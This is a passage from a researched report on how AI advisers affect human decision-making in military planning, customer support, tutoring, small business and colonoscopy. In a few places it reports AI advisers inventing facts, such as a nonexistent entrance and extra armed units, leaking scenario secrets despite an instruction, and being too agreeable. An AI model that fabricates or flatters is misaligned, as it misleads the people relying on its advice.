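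Each participant controlled a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. Sending any of them to a threat identified it, and the participant then chose which one should deal with it. For example, the drone might report that a person loitering near the site was a lost civilian, and the participant could send the guard to help. In the low-demand scenarios, five threats came one after another over ten minutes, while the high-demand scenarios had 14 threats that could overlap. Everyone played both levels with and without the adviser, in varying order.

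The adviser combined three OpenAI models that newer models have since surpassed. At the start, o1 spent about two minutes writing a plan for the whole scenario, using the mission's goals, the available units, a list of threats and US Army manuals. Participants never saw this plan. Whenever the simulation's event log changed, a faster model, o1-mini, turned the plan into a suggested next step within about ten seconds. GPT-4o answered typed questions. When asked what to do if no guard was free, it suggested the armed unit.

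Most of the suggestions looked credible to the researchers, although they had built the system and did not measure its accuracy. The system invented some answers. GPT-4o put the main entrance on the north side of the site, where the map showed water, and told a participant that more armed units were available when there was only one. The adviser could also reveal threats that had not happened yet, because o1 had been given the scenario files and an instruction to keep them secret did not always work. This leak could only have made the adviser more useful than a real one would be.

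Participants rarely talked to the AI adviser. In an average scenario they gave about four yes-or-no replies and asked one proper question. But they spent about a fifth of their time looking at it.

| | Low demand, no adviser | Low demand, adviser | High demand, no adviser | High demand, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
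| Seconds until investigated | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Further seconds until resolved | 69.1 | 89.6 | 64.1 | 50.6 |
| Seconds spent looking at the simulation | 363 | 269 | 386 | 312 |

The adviser did not measurably improve threat outcomes or response times. It seems to have done harm when demand was high, because participants sent a unit to an average of only 9.4 of the 14 threats, compared with 11.7 without it. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was "comparable across conditions", which understates this result. Their eye-tracking data suggest that it arose because people spent over a minute less of each scenario watching the simulation when the adviser was on. That lost time seems to have mattered with 14 threats but not with five.

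They still resolved almost the same number of threats with the adviser as without it, just under six of the 14. Without the adviser, they resolved about half of the threats they reached, compared with just over 60% with it. Perhaps the suggestions helped them finish what they had started while new threats went unnoticed, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Until a unit reaches a threat, nobody knows whether it is a false alarm or an armed intruder.

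Participants also trusted the adviser less when they were busy, rating it 52.5 out of 100 compared with 70.0 when demand was low. This may have been good judgment. The adviser had no data on where the units were, so it couldn't identify the closest one, and this limitation matters most when several threats compete for the same few units.

In the earlier model of the gain from advice, users are as accurate with an adviser on the screen as they are alone, so the model leaves out any harm from distraction. Here, just having to watch the adviser appears to have made people worse at part of the task.

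#### What ten people can show

Ten people are enough to detect a large effect that most of them share, especially when the study compares each person with themselves. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in threats investigated under high demand is 8 to 25 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some of the paper's other test statistics don't match the *p*-values beside them, but those for this comparison do.

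Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Scores varied so much that a ten-percentage-point rise in threats resolved, or 1.4 more out of 14, could easily have gone undetected.

The experiment also provides little evidence about soldiers. Its participants were learning the simulator and the adviser at the same time, whereas a trained operator would have more attention to spare. The task may also have been too easy to need advice, since the answer was nearly always to send a suitable unit and leave it there. The adviser's design added to the difficulty, because people had to read full sentences in a separate window. A two-word prompt next to the threat on the map might have taken very little of their attention. Price and colleagues wonder whether such an adviser belongs in slower work, and military planning staffs usually have hours to work with.

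### A brigade that kept models out of the plan

In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division fought a ten-day mock battle at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Its staff had spent a year building language models into their work. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, the commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said the brigade could issue a warning order less than half an hour after receiving its own orders from division. A warning order tells subordinate units that a mission is coming so they can start preparing.

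Three captains from the same staff described the rotation for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their article adds detail but isn't independent confirmation. They give the time for a warning order as one hour and report that the brigade produced three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each. They say most brigades are slower. Army planners are supposed to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to their subordinates.

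The staff used the models mostly before and after the planning itself. When the division's order arrived, an AI tool extracted the tasks, limits and deadlines for the staff to check. The staff then worked out a plan by hand. The plans officer stood at a map and talked through the plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed him and other officers added details. Thirty minutes later, a model had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format.

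Bell and the captains give different reasons for not letting models develop courses of action. Bell said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The captains argue that deciding where to concentrate force and how much risk to accept is the commander's job, a reason that would still apply if the models were excellent. Neither account reports a comparison between a model's plans and the staff's, so the brigade's view rests on professional judgment.

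Bell believes the time saved helped the brigade to fight. Battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead, rehearsed, built extra obstacles and held off an enemy that used chemical attacks and robots. But these are the unit's own accounts, and nobody ran the same battle with the same staff and no AI for comparison. A year spent improving the planning process might have made the brigade faster anyway. The claims about speed are easier to believe than the claim about the defence, because drafting time is easy to measure, while a successful defence depends on many other things.

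#### Who catches the errors

The captains report that the models' drafts contained incorrect unit names, reversed phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement) and control measures that did not exist. Some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Any of these errors could have led a unit to miss a rendezvous or fire on its own side. Section chiefs caught them, but the captains could not report any errors that went unnoticed.

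To catch a wrong travel time, an officer needs a rough idea of the right one. Someone who has planned many road moves may sense at once that two hours is too short, while a new lieutenant may find two hours as believable as three. Officers develop that sense partly by doing the calculations and drafting the orders themselves. If a model takes over this work, the Army will need another way to train the next section chiefs. The captains want officer schools to teach people how to validate AI output, but knowing that it needs checking doesn't give officers the experience to do so.

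Another of the brigade's uses of AI looks better suited to junior staff. The executive officer had a model write awkward questions about the plan and took them to a meeting. One example was what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through half an hour early. A good question makes people imagine how the plan could fail, which is the step in Klein's model that novices find hardest, and a poor one wastes only a few minutes.

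Saving time on writing can also create more to read. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes another staff exercise in which intelligence and executive summaries grew from about three pages to an average of 20 once a model wrote them. At 500 words a page, that is roughly 40 minutes of reading instead of six. The staff also fed the model's summaries back into it, and by the third day the model was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead. The article calls this the exercise's most significant discovery, but reusing the summaries could equally spread an early mistake through all the model's later output.

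#### When the model proposes the plan

A war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 supports the brigade's caution. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team on a staff officers' course that used Donovan, a planning system running GPT-4o. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

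In another exercise that month, student strategists wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the model considered Taiwan, because the scenario didn't mention it. This is another example of shared errors. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that such models are inherently incapable of the reasoning that unprecedented situations demand. One omission by a model released in 2024 is weak support for that claim, and they describe their own evidence as anecdotal.

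### Air Force tools that beat human planners

The US Air Force has reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the brigade. Since 2025 it has run a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies build planning tools and military staff try them over a couple of weeks.

In the second experiment, people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude admitted that not all the AI's plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's account was more favorable, saying that the software was about as accurate as people and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations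 from 70% to over 90%.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force on the third experiment, held in September 2025. Of the best tool's courses of action, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human planners'. The tools took less than a minute, while the planners took about 19 minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship, and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People forgot parts of the roughly 20 pages of briefing documents everyone received, but the software did not. The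 company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework.

Seven teams entered tools, and the 97% figure is for the best one. Henley gives no scores for the other six and doesn't say how many plans the judges assessed. An average across all seven would be a fairer guide to what a unit might get if it bought one of these tools.

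Later experiments have not filled these gaps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the Air Force linked several tools together in May 2026, and that a captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. But the team had had a week's practice by then, and Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* notes that developers were improving the tools as they went. A further experiment in July compared runs with and without the tools, which is the comparison that would help most, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the runs without giving figures.

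### Why the brigade and the Air Force disagree

The two services used different software. Bell's brigade had language models trained on military doctrine. The Air Force's tools were built specifically to match aircraft, weapons and supporting units to targets, and at least the winning tool worked from carefully prepared data. The Air Force hasn't said how many of these tools relied on language models.

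The tasks differed just as much. An Air Force planner had to choose a workable combination from a list, and a spreadsheet already gave each weapon's chance of success. A brigade planner has to judge which hill hides a tank from view, where the enemy will probably attack and how tired the infantry will be when they arrive, and much of that information isn't in any spreadsheet.

Some evidence supports Bell's complaint about space. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted a commercial Palantir platform to write courses of action for battalions. It produced good plans for some scenarios, but its output was inconsistent and it could not work properly with map graphics. Price and colleagues' adviser, which had only a general description of the site, invented an entrance.

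Goecks and Waytowich (2024) found more mixed results with COA-GPT, a planning system from the US Army Research Laboratory. They gave versions of GPT-4 the coordinates of friendly and enemy units and asked for a plan to cross a river and seize an objective. They then ran the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Working from text alone, the system scored higher on average than earlier algorithms that had learned by trial and error. When it also received an image of the map, it outperformed them only after a person corrected its plans.

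That experiment included no human planners, and its results depended heavily on how plans were scored. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit lost. COA-GPT's plans scored well despite losing more friendly units than the other algorithms' plans, so a commander might have rejected a high-scoring plan.

The Air Force's measure has a similar limit, because a "viable" plan could work but may not be the best one or even finished. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's plans "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Bell and the captains had a higher standard, a plan that a commander would choose and take responsibility for.

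The people being compared also differed in their skill at the task. To see how much this matters, we can put the Air Force's figures into the earlier model and treat each plan as either valid or invalid. If a planner is right 48% of the time and the tool 97%, the gain is 0.504*p* − 0.014*q*, so almost any willingness to accept good plans is enough for the tool to help. Now suppose that an experienced planner is right 90% of the time and the tool 70%, like the unadjusted algorithm in the second Air Force experiment. The gain becomes 0.07*p* − 0.27*q*, and the tool helps only if *p* is more than about 3.9 times *q*.

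Together, these differences could account for the whole conflict. How much each contributes is unknown, because nobody has published a test of both kinds of tool and both kinds of planner on the same problem.

Ohlund's main caveat also makes his experiment more relevant to junior decision-makers, because the participants had the job of deciding but little experience of the problems in front of them. The best tool beat people by the widest margin under those conditions. But the participants' inexperience would also make it hard to spot the 3% of plans that were invalid, or a sensor that won't work in cloud. The Air Force compared machines with people, so its figures don't measure how often people using the tools would have caught such mistakes.

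The Army is still trying to generate plans with AI. In July 2026 it tried COA-GPT with soldiers in a large exercise in California, where leaders could direct it by drawing on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) still calls it experimental, and lists which skills planners will need to work with it as a question for future research.

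### A commander who is always available

The captains left judgments about risk and priorities to their commander. In February 2025 another US Army officer, Major Mike Eads, tried to make his commander's judgment available when the commander was elsewhere. Eads, then executive officer of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, set up ChatGPT to answer as the commander, Colonel Donald Neal, would. He named the persona D6.1 after Neal's callsign, Dragoon 6.

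In *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, Eads (2025) describes building the Neal persona. He had ChatGPT interview him about Neal for about eight hours over several sessions, then added Neal's written guidance on leadership and staff work and the results of a Myers-Briggs personality test. He then tried the persona on real staff work and refined it.

During a command post exercise, D6.1 analysed the mission from higher headquarters and wrote a problem statement, a mission statement and planning guidance. It also took under 30 seconds to produce criteria for comparing courses of action. Staff often have to wait for the commander to provide or approve these, and Eads says D6.1 let them keep working.

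He reports that planning took almost half as long as before. But the regiment also stopped making slides, moved its planning onto a shared digital map, had its sections work in parallel and settled for rougher plans, so it's impossible to separate out D6.1's contribution. Eads doesn't report putting the same questions to Neal and comparing the answers, so it's unclear how good the imitation was.

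#### What a junior officer could gain

Eads had been an officer since 2012 and knew Neal well enough to answer questions about him for eight hours. But he wants the whole staff to share the persona, and the newest members would benefit most.

A lieutenant on the night shift might have to prepare options for defending a bridge without knowing whether the colonel would rather hold it whatever the losses or save his troops for the next day. She can guess, wake him or wait until morning. With D6.1, she has an answer in seconds and can ask follow-up questions she might be embarrassed to ask a colonel. She might then bring him a better draft and use their ten minutes together on the hard part. If the persona explains its answers, she may also start to learn what senior officers weigh in such decisions. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

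#### What happens if the persona is wrong

D6.1 is largely Eads's picture of Neal, supplemented by what Neal has written about himself. Experts often can't state what they know. Intensive-care nurses, for example, could spot infections before they could explain how. Neal might write in a command philosophy that he values speed, but not what makes him uneasy about a particular road. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a hypothetical digital twin that has trained alongside its commander for years, in simulation and elsewhere. Such a twin could in principle capture how a commander actually decides, which eight hours of interviews with a subordinate can't.

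The persona also doesn't know what the commander learned an hour ago. Suppose it tells the lieutenant that Neal puts speed first, and she rates her options on that basis. But Neal has just heard that fuel is short and now wants the slower option. Either she has lost the night's work or, worse, he is in a hurry and approves her recommendation without asking how she rated the options.

Sharing the persona could make such a mistake harder to notice, because five sections that all consult D6.1 will agree with one another and may see no need to ask the colonel what he wants. If each section guessed on its own, they would probably disagree, and someone would go and ask him. A language model may also be too agreeable to stand in for a demanding boss. In the CAE experiment, GPT-4o granted a participant armed units that didn't exist, and a model playing the colonel might just as readily tell a lieutenant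 that he would accept her plan.

Eads recognises the danger of over-reliance and calls for disciplined review, but this kind of advice is unusually awkward to check. The lieutenant can check a claim about a road against the map, but she can only be sure what Neal thinks by asking Neal, and D6.1 is meant to save her from having to ask.

#### What happens if the persona replaces the conversation

Even an accurate persona could leave junior officers worse prepared. Orders rarely cover everything that happens, so subordinates need to understand their commander's purpose well enough to adapt when they can't reach him. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, a study by the US Army officer Shattuck, treats this as something commanders have to communicate. A lieutenant who has learned only to ask D6.1, and not how Neal thinks, can't adapt this way when the network fails.

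In *Commander, Don't Give Up Your Voice!*, Torrence (2026) says staff officers used to learn how a commander thought by listening in meetings, noticing which ideas recurred, and having their drafts corrected. Torrence, who commands a signal battalion, is writing about letters and speeches, but people learn tactical judgment in much the same way. The corrections matter most, because a junior officer learns from them where she has misunderstood the commander.

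The commander learns from these conversations too. A lieutenant's question may reveal that an order was unclear, or that she isn't ready to run a night shift alone. She may also know something he doesn't, and a real colonel can change his mind and take responsibility for the new decision. D6.1 can't authorise anything, so if she acts on its answer, she takes a risk that nobody with the authority to accept it has approved.

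Torrence still wants staffs to build personas, provided that commanders argue with the drafts and correct them. The same approach could work for D6.1. Each day, Neal could answer a few of the questions his staff had put to the persona before looking at its replies. This would take minutes, show the regiment how often the persona was right and keep the persona up to date. If the lieutenants also wrote down their guesses before asking, he could see whether they were getting better at predicting his answers without it.

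## Support agents, tutors and small-business owners: who gains from expert advice at work

Major Eads built his commander's persona largely from his own description of the commander. A company can do better if it has records of what its experts did and how each case turned out. Customer-support departments have millions of such records, and software trained on them has helped new and weak agents far more than good ones. A tool for maths tutors also helped the weaker tutors most. But when researchers gave Kenyan business owners a general AI adviser, the weaker owners lost money and the stronger ones probably gained. Much of the difference seems to come from how much work the advice leaves to the user.

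### Passing on the habits of the best agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small US businesses that needed help with things like payroll or a lost password. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. The company introduced an AI tool for the agents mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

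The best agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, but they would struggle to write down when to ask what. The tool's developer avoided the need for written rules by training GPT-3 further on past chats, each labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. Chats by top performers got extra weight, so the model learned what a good agent would typically write next. More training made its replies more likely to show empathy and point to the right technical documents.

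During a live chat, the tool suggested replies that only the agent could see. If good agents usually asked about the caps lock key when a customer couldn't log in, the model would probably suggest the same question, and a new agent could send it without knowing why it was a good one. In terms of Klein's model, the agent would receive the typical action without having to recognise the situation. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them. The tool made no suggestion when it had too few past examples.

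Two trainers had to introduce everyone to the tool, so agents got it at different times. This let the researchers compare each agent's change in performance with that of agents who didn't have it yet. Managers chose the order, which makes the evidence weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. A pilot did randomise about 50 agents and gave similar results, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they had to compare the agents who got the tool with everyone else.

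Support agents with the AI tool solved 15% more problems per hour, an increase from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 problems per hour, and those with over a year's experience gained nothing. Agents who had used the tool since joining were as productive after two months as agents without it were after more than six.

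The most skilled agents also solved a slightly smaller share of customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. They may have found the suggestions distracting, or accepted an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Even so, they followed more suggestions over time. That could eventually make the tool worse too, because it learns from their chats.

The time saved also varied with how common the problem was. Chats became about 10% shorter for the most common topics, 14% shorter for moderately rare ones and 11% shorter for the rarest. This fits the earlier model, since even novices can handle common problems such as password resets, and the software had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from.

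### A randomised test at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the randomised evidence that the first study lacked. In January and February 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested an assistant based on its Qwen language models with 5,940 support agents, who had all been in the job for less than a year. A random half could see its diagnosis of each customer's problem and its proposed solution, and could send either with one click.

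Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and agents identified the problem about 8% faster. But customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often. The assistant may have improved only the conversation, since company rules still limited the solutions an agent could offer.

The effect again varied widely with agents' earlier ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by an estimated 0.28 among the top fifth. Both estimates may overstate the effect. The lowest-rated agents with the assistant went from 2.18 to 2.98, a rise of 0.80, so an effect of 0.81 implies that similar agents without it didn't improve at all. But some improvement would be expected anyway, because some agents with very low ratings over four weeks have just been unlucky, and new agents usually get better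 with practice. Some of the top fifth will also have been lucky, so their ratings would tend to fall even without the assistant.

Some evidence beyond the ratings also suggests that the assistant harmed the best agents' work. Their customers came back to support slightly more often, and using the assistant slowed their replies. Agents in this job handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the best ones started switching to other customers more often, leaving the first one waiting.

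### What happened when the tool stopped working

The American company's tool sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed it, and almost every chat went without suggestions. These outages let Brynjolfsson and colleagues test whether agents had learned from the tool. If the agents had only been copying its suggestions, they should have slowed to their old pace or below it.

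When the tool was down, support agents' chats were still 15 to 25% shorter than before they had it. Agents were little faster than before if the outage came one month after they started using the tool, but clearly faster after three months. Those who had followed many of its suggestions from the start improved quickly, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement during outages even after long access. The researchers conclude that agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted.

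This is better evidence of learning than Penda's falling rate of red alerts, because the agents were working without the tool. It also counts against the fear that they were losing skills they already had. But the outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers who got in touch then may have had different problems. It is also a little suspicious that agents seem to have saved more time during outages than with the tool running, when chats were only 10 to 15% shorter. Learning alone can't explain that, unless reading the suggestions was slowing them down.

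The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. A chat can also be short because the customer gave up. Agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them most closely may have been people who learn quickly anyway.

An outage of a few hours doesn't show what an agent would remember after six months without the tool. The comparison also depends on knowing how fast each agent worked before getting the tool, which is impossible for those who had it from their first day. The outages therefore provide very little evidence about these agents, who are most at risk of never-skilling.

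### Tutors with expert phrases to hand

A maths tutor whose pupil has just made a mistake has a few seconds to choose between giving the answer, saying "good try" and asking a question that helps the pupil find the error. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a tool to help with this choice. The trial involved 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 American pupils in grades 3 to 6 by text chat between March and May 2024.

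The researchers had asked experienced teachers to think aloud as they responded to pupils' mistakes, and turned that reasoning into instructions for a language model. When a tutor pressed a button, the system removed names from the last few messages, sent the messages to the model and showed three possible replies. The tutor could edit a reply, ask for new ones or pick a different teaching strategy from a list.

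Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access to the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% for the tutors the company had rated lowest, and from 61% to 68% for the least experienced. The gains were smaller for higher-rated and more experienced tutors. Pupils of weaker tutors with the tool did at least as well as pupils of stronger tutors without it.

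These are the effects of having the button, whether or not the tutor pressed it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in only about 29% of sessions. Messages from tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, and contained less generic praise. All the tutors had already been trained in similar methods, so the tool may have helped partly by reminding them at the right moment. Some of the 18 tutors interviewed found its wording "too smart" for young children and had to simplify it.

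Pupils' end-of-year test scores did not rise significantly, but most pupils had few sessions and switched between tutors who had the tool and tutors who did not. Wang and colleagues leave for later research how well tutors retain what they learn from the tool. The tutors may have learned to ask better questions themselves, or they may still depend on the tool to supply them.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a later British trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi. The LearnLM model drafted every message to the pupil, and an expert tutor revised each draft until satisfied. Among 165 pupils, those who had this help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone. According to the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, the tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts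 with little or no editing. Several said they had learned teaching methods from the model. In *Launched*, which announces a larger trial, Eedi calls the first results "signposts, not conclusions". The first trial also relied on experts to catch bad drafts, so it doesn't show that a new tutor could do so.

### Tutors who resisted advice without judging it better

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether tutors know when to take such advice. They had 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective, meaning specific and tied to effort. Everyone first took a short lesson on the subject. The advice came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers picked the examples so that it was right 80% of the time.

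| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no advice | 74.9% | 48.4% | 69.6% |
| Tutors, with the AI's verdict | 79.4% | 34.0% | 70.3% |
| Public, no advice | 77.7% | 46.4% | 71.4% |
| Public, with the AI's verdict | 86.6% | 24.5% | 74.2% |

The public followed the AI more than tutors did, whether it was right or wrong, and gained more because it was usually right. Tutors gained almost nothing. Both groups would have done better by copying every AI verdict.

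The figures also give rough values for the earlier model. The chance of accepting right advice when wrong (*p*) was about 0.18 for tutors and 0.40 for the public. The chance of accepting wrong advice when right (*q*) was about 0.30 for tutors and 0.47 for the public. So tutors were more resistant to advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. A written explanation made people more willing to follow the AI in both cases and added about five seconds to each judgment.

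Chen and colleagues call these tutors, whose average age was 22, experts, but unaided they were no more accurate than the public. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people have a trained professional's confidence without being better at the task. An expert who was more accurate might have good reason to overrule the AI.

### Kenyan business owners with an AI adviser

The advice in these studies came as a finished sentence or a yes-or-no verdict. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested much more open-ended advice. From May to November 2023 they followed 640 people who ran small Kenyan businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4-based adviser any question through WhatsApp, and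 the others received a standard business guide.

The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions and offered to expand on any of them. When a fast-food seller asked how to beat the stalls next door, it suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and cleanliness. All five are sensible, but the seller still has to decide which would attract enough customers to pay for itself. Owners with access received about 24 suggestions on average over the experiment.

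On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did about 8% worse with it than similar owners without it, while the stronger half did about 15% better. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and says only that strong owners "may have benefited". That caution is justified because the gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is stronger for the loss among weaker owners and for the gap between the groups.

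#### Same advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues found no sign that stronger owners asked better questions, which would be the obvious explanation. Strong and weak owners asked about similar topics at similar length and received similar advice. A program trained to guess from the questions whether an owner was strong or weak did no better than chance.

Weaker and stronger owners made different changes to their businesses. When weaker owners described their recent changes, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. A price cut is easy to understand and carry out, but it loses money unless it brings in enough extra customers. Stronger owners with the adviser described more specific changes. One internet café started renting out gaming accessories, and another owner found a different source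 of power for blackouts.

Price cuts and advertising can't easily explain the whole loss. If only the extra 12 in every 100 owners who made these changes had suffered, each would have had to lose about two-thirds of their revenue and profit for the average to fall by 8%. Either the word search missed many similar changes or weaker owners made other mistakes. Stronger owners may also have had more money or better staff to carry out an unusual idea. The experiment did not separate good judgment from these advantages, and the researchers don't know whether better guidance would improve the weaker owners' choices.

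### Suggestions ready to use and advice that needs adapting

The Kenyan study's researchers later wrote *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. It argues that weak performers gain from AI when they can use its output almost unchanged. On open-ended tasks, the result depends on the user's ability to choose among suggestions and fit them to the situation, which weak performers lack.

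A support agent considers one short reply that the software has already matched to the conversation. A tutor picks from three replies and may need to put the chosen one in simpler words. A Kenyan business owner has to work out what each of two dozen ideas would cost, choose one, put it into practice and notice if it isn't working. Each extra step requires more of the experience that the advice was supposed to replace. The less-experienced fire commanders had a similar problem: they could see the facts but couldn't tell which ones mattered.

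This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of advice. The tools also drew on different information. The support software was trained on thousands of the company's own chats and their results, while the Kenyan adviser had general training, a short description of local businesses and whatever the owner typed. Its suggestions may therefore have been less suitable as well as harder to use. Finished suggestions can also mislead people. The inexperienced mammogram readers received a single category and usually followed it when it was wrong.

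The researchers recommend tighter limits for junior staff, such as a checklist before acting, a warning about tactics that destroy profit, and a person to consult when the stakes are high. They also suggest giving the adviser the user's accounts, so that it could rule out a discount the business can't afford. The software would then do some of the selecting for the user, as the restricted display did for novice firefighters.

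### How far this applies to urgent decisions

Support agents and tutors decide quickly, with somebody waiting for an answer, but their mistakes do little harm and are easy to repair. If an agent suggests the wrong fix, the customer says it didn't work and the agent can suggest another. A tutor who gives away one answer can ask a better question about the next problem. By contrast, the junior doctor from the first section can't take back fluid that has already overloaded a patient's weak heart.

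Fast feedback also makes these jobs unusually good places to learn from advice. An agent may see the effect of dozens of suggestions in a week, which is close to the condition Kahneman and Klein set for developing sound intuition. A clinical officer who sends a child home may never hear what happened, and an officer cadet may never face the same decision twice, so the learning seen during the outages could be much weaker in those jobs. The Kenyan owners had little time pressure, but their feedback was closer to the clinical officer's than to the support agent's. It was slow and unclear because sales rise and fall for many reasons.

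Even fast feedback can be misleading. At Alibaba, customers gave higher ratings although their problems came back just as often, so an agent who learned from the ratings would have become more pleasant to deal with but no better at solving problems. Any hospital that tried to train an adviser on its best doctors' past cases would face the same difficulty. A support company usually knows within the hour whether a chat solved the problem, while a hospital may need days to find out whether a drowsy patient had sepsis and may never learn whether a different treatment would have worked better.

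## Endoscopists and trainees: what happens to skill when the AI is removed

Customer-support agents kept some of their speed when their AI tool crashed, but nobody checked whether they were still solving problems. Bowel examinations are a better test of unaided skill because hospitals count what doctors find. Researchers have measured how well doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. Performance fell in Poland, did not fall in Japan and changed little in Norway. Experiments with learners have also produced conflicting results, possibly because they tested different kinds of help.

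In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer, and removing them prevents some cancers. AI tools analyse the video live and draw a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while doctors were using it.

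### A fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed ENDO-AID, an Olympus detection tool, in late 2021. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in roughly the three months after.

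Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before routine AI use (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterward (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience, so the study has no data on juniors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, states that the fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but the study included no inexperienced endoscopists.

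A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in those months, and several things did. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in only 14.8% of patients under 60, compared with 35.6% of older ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. If they hurried because the clinics were busier, they would have found fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

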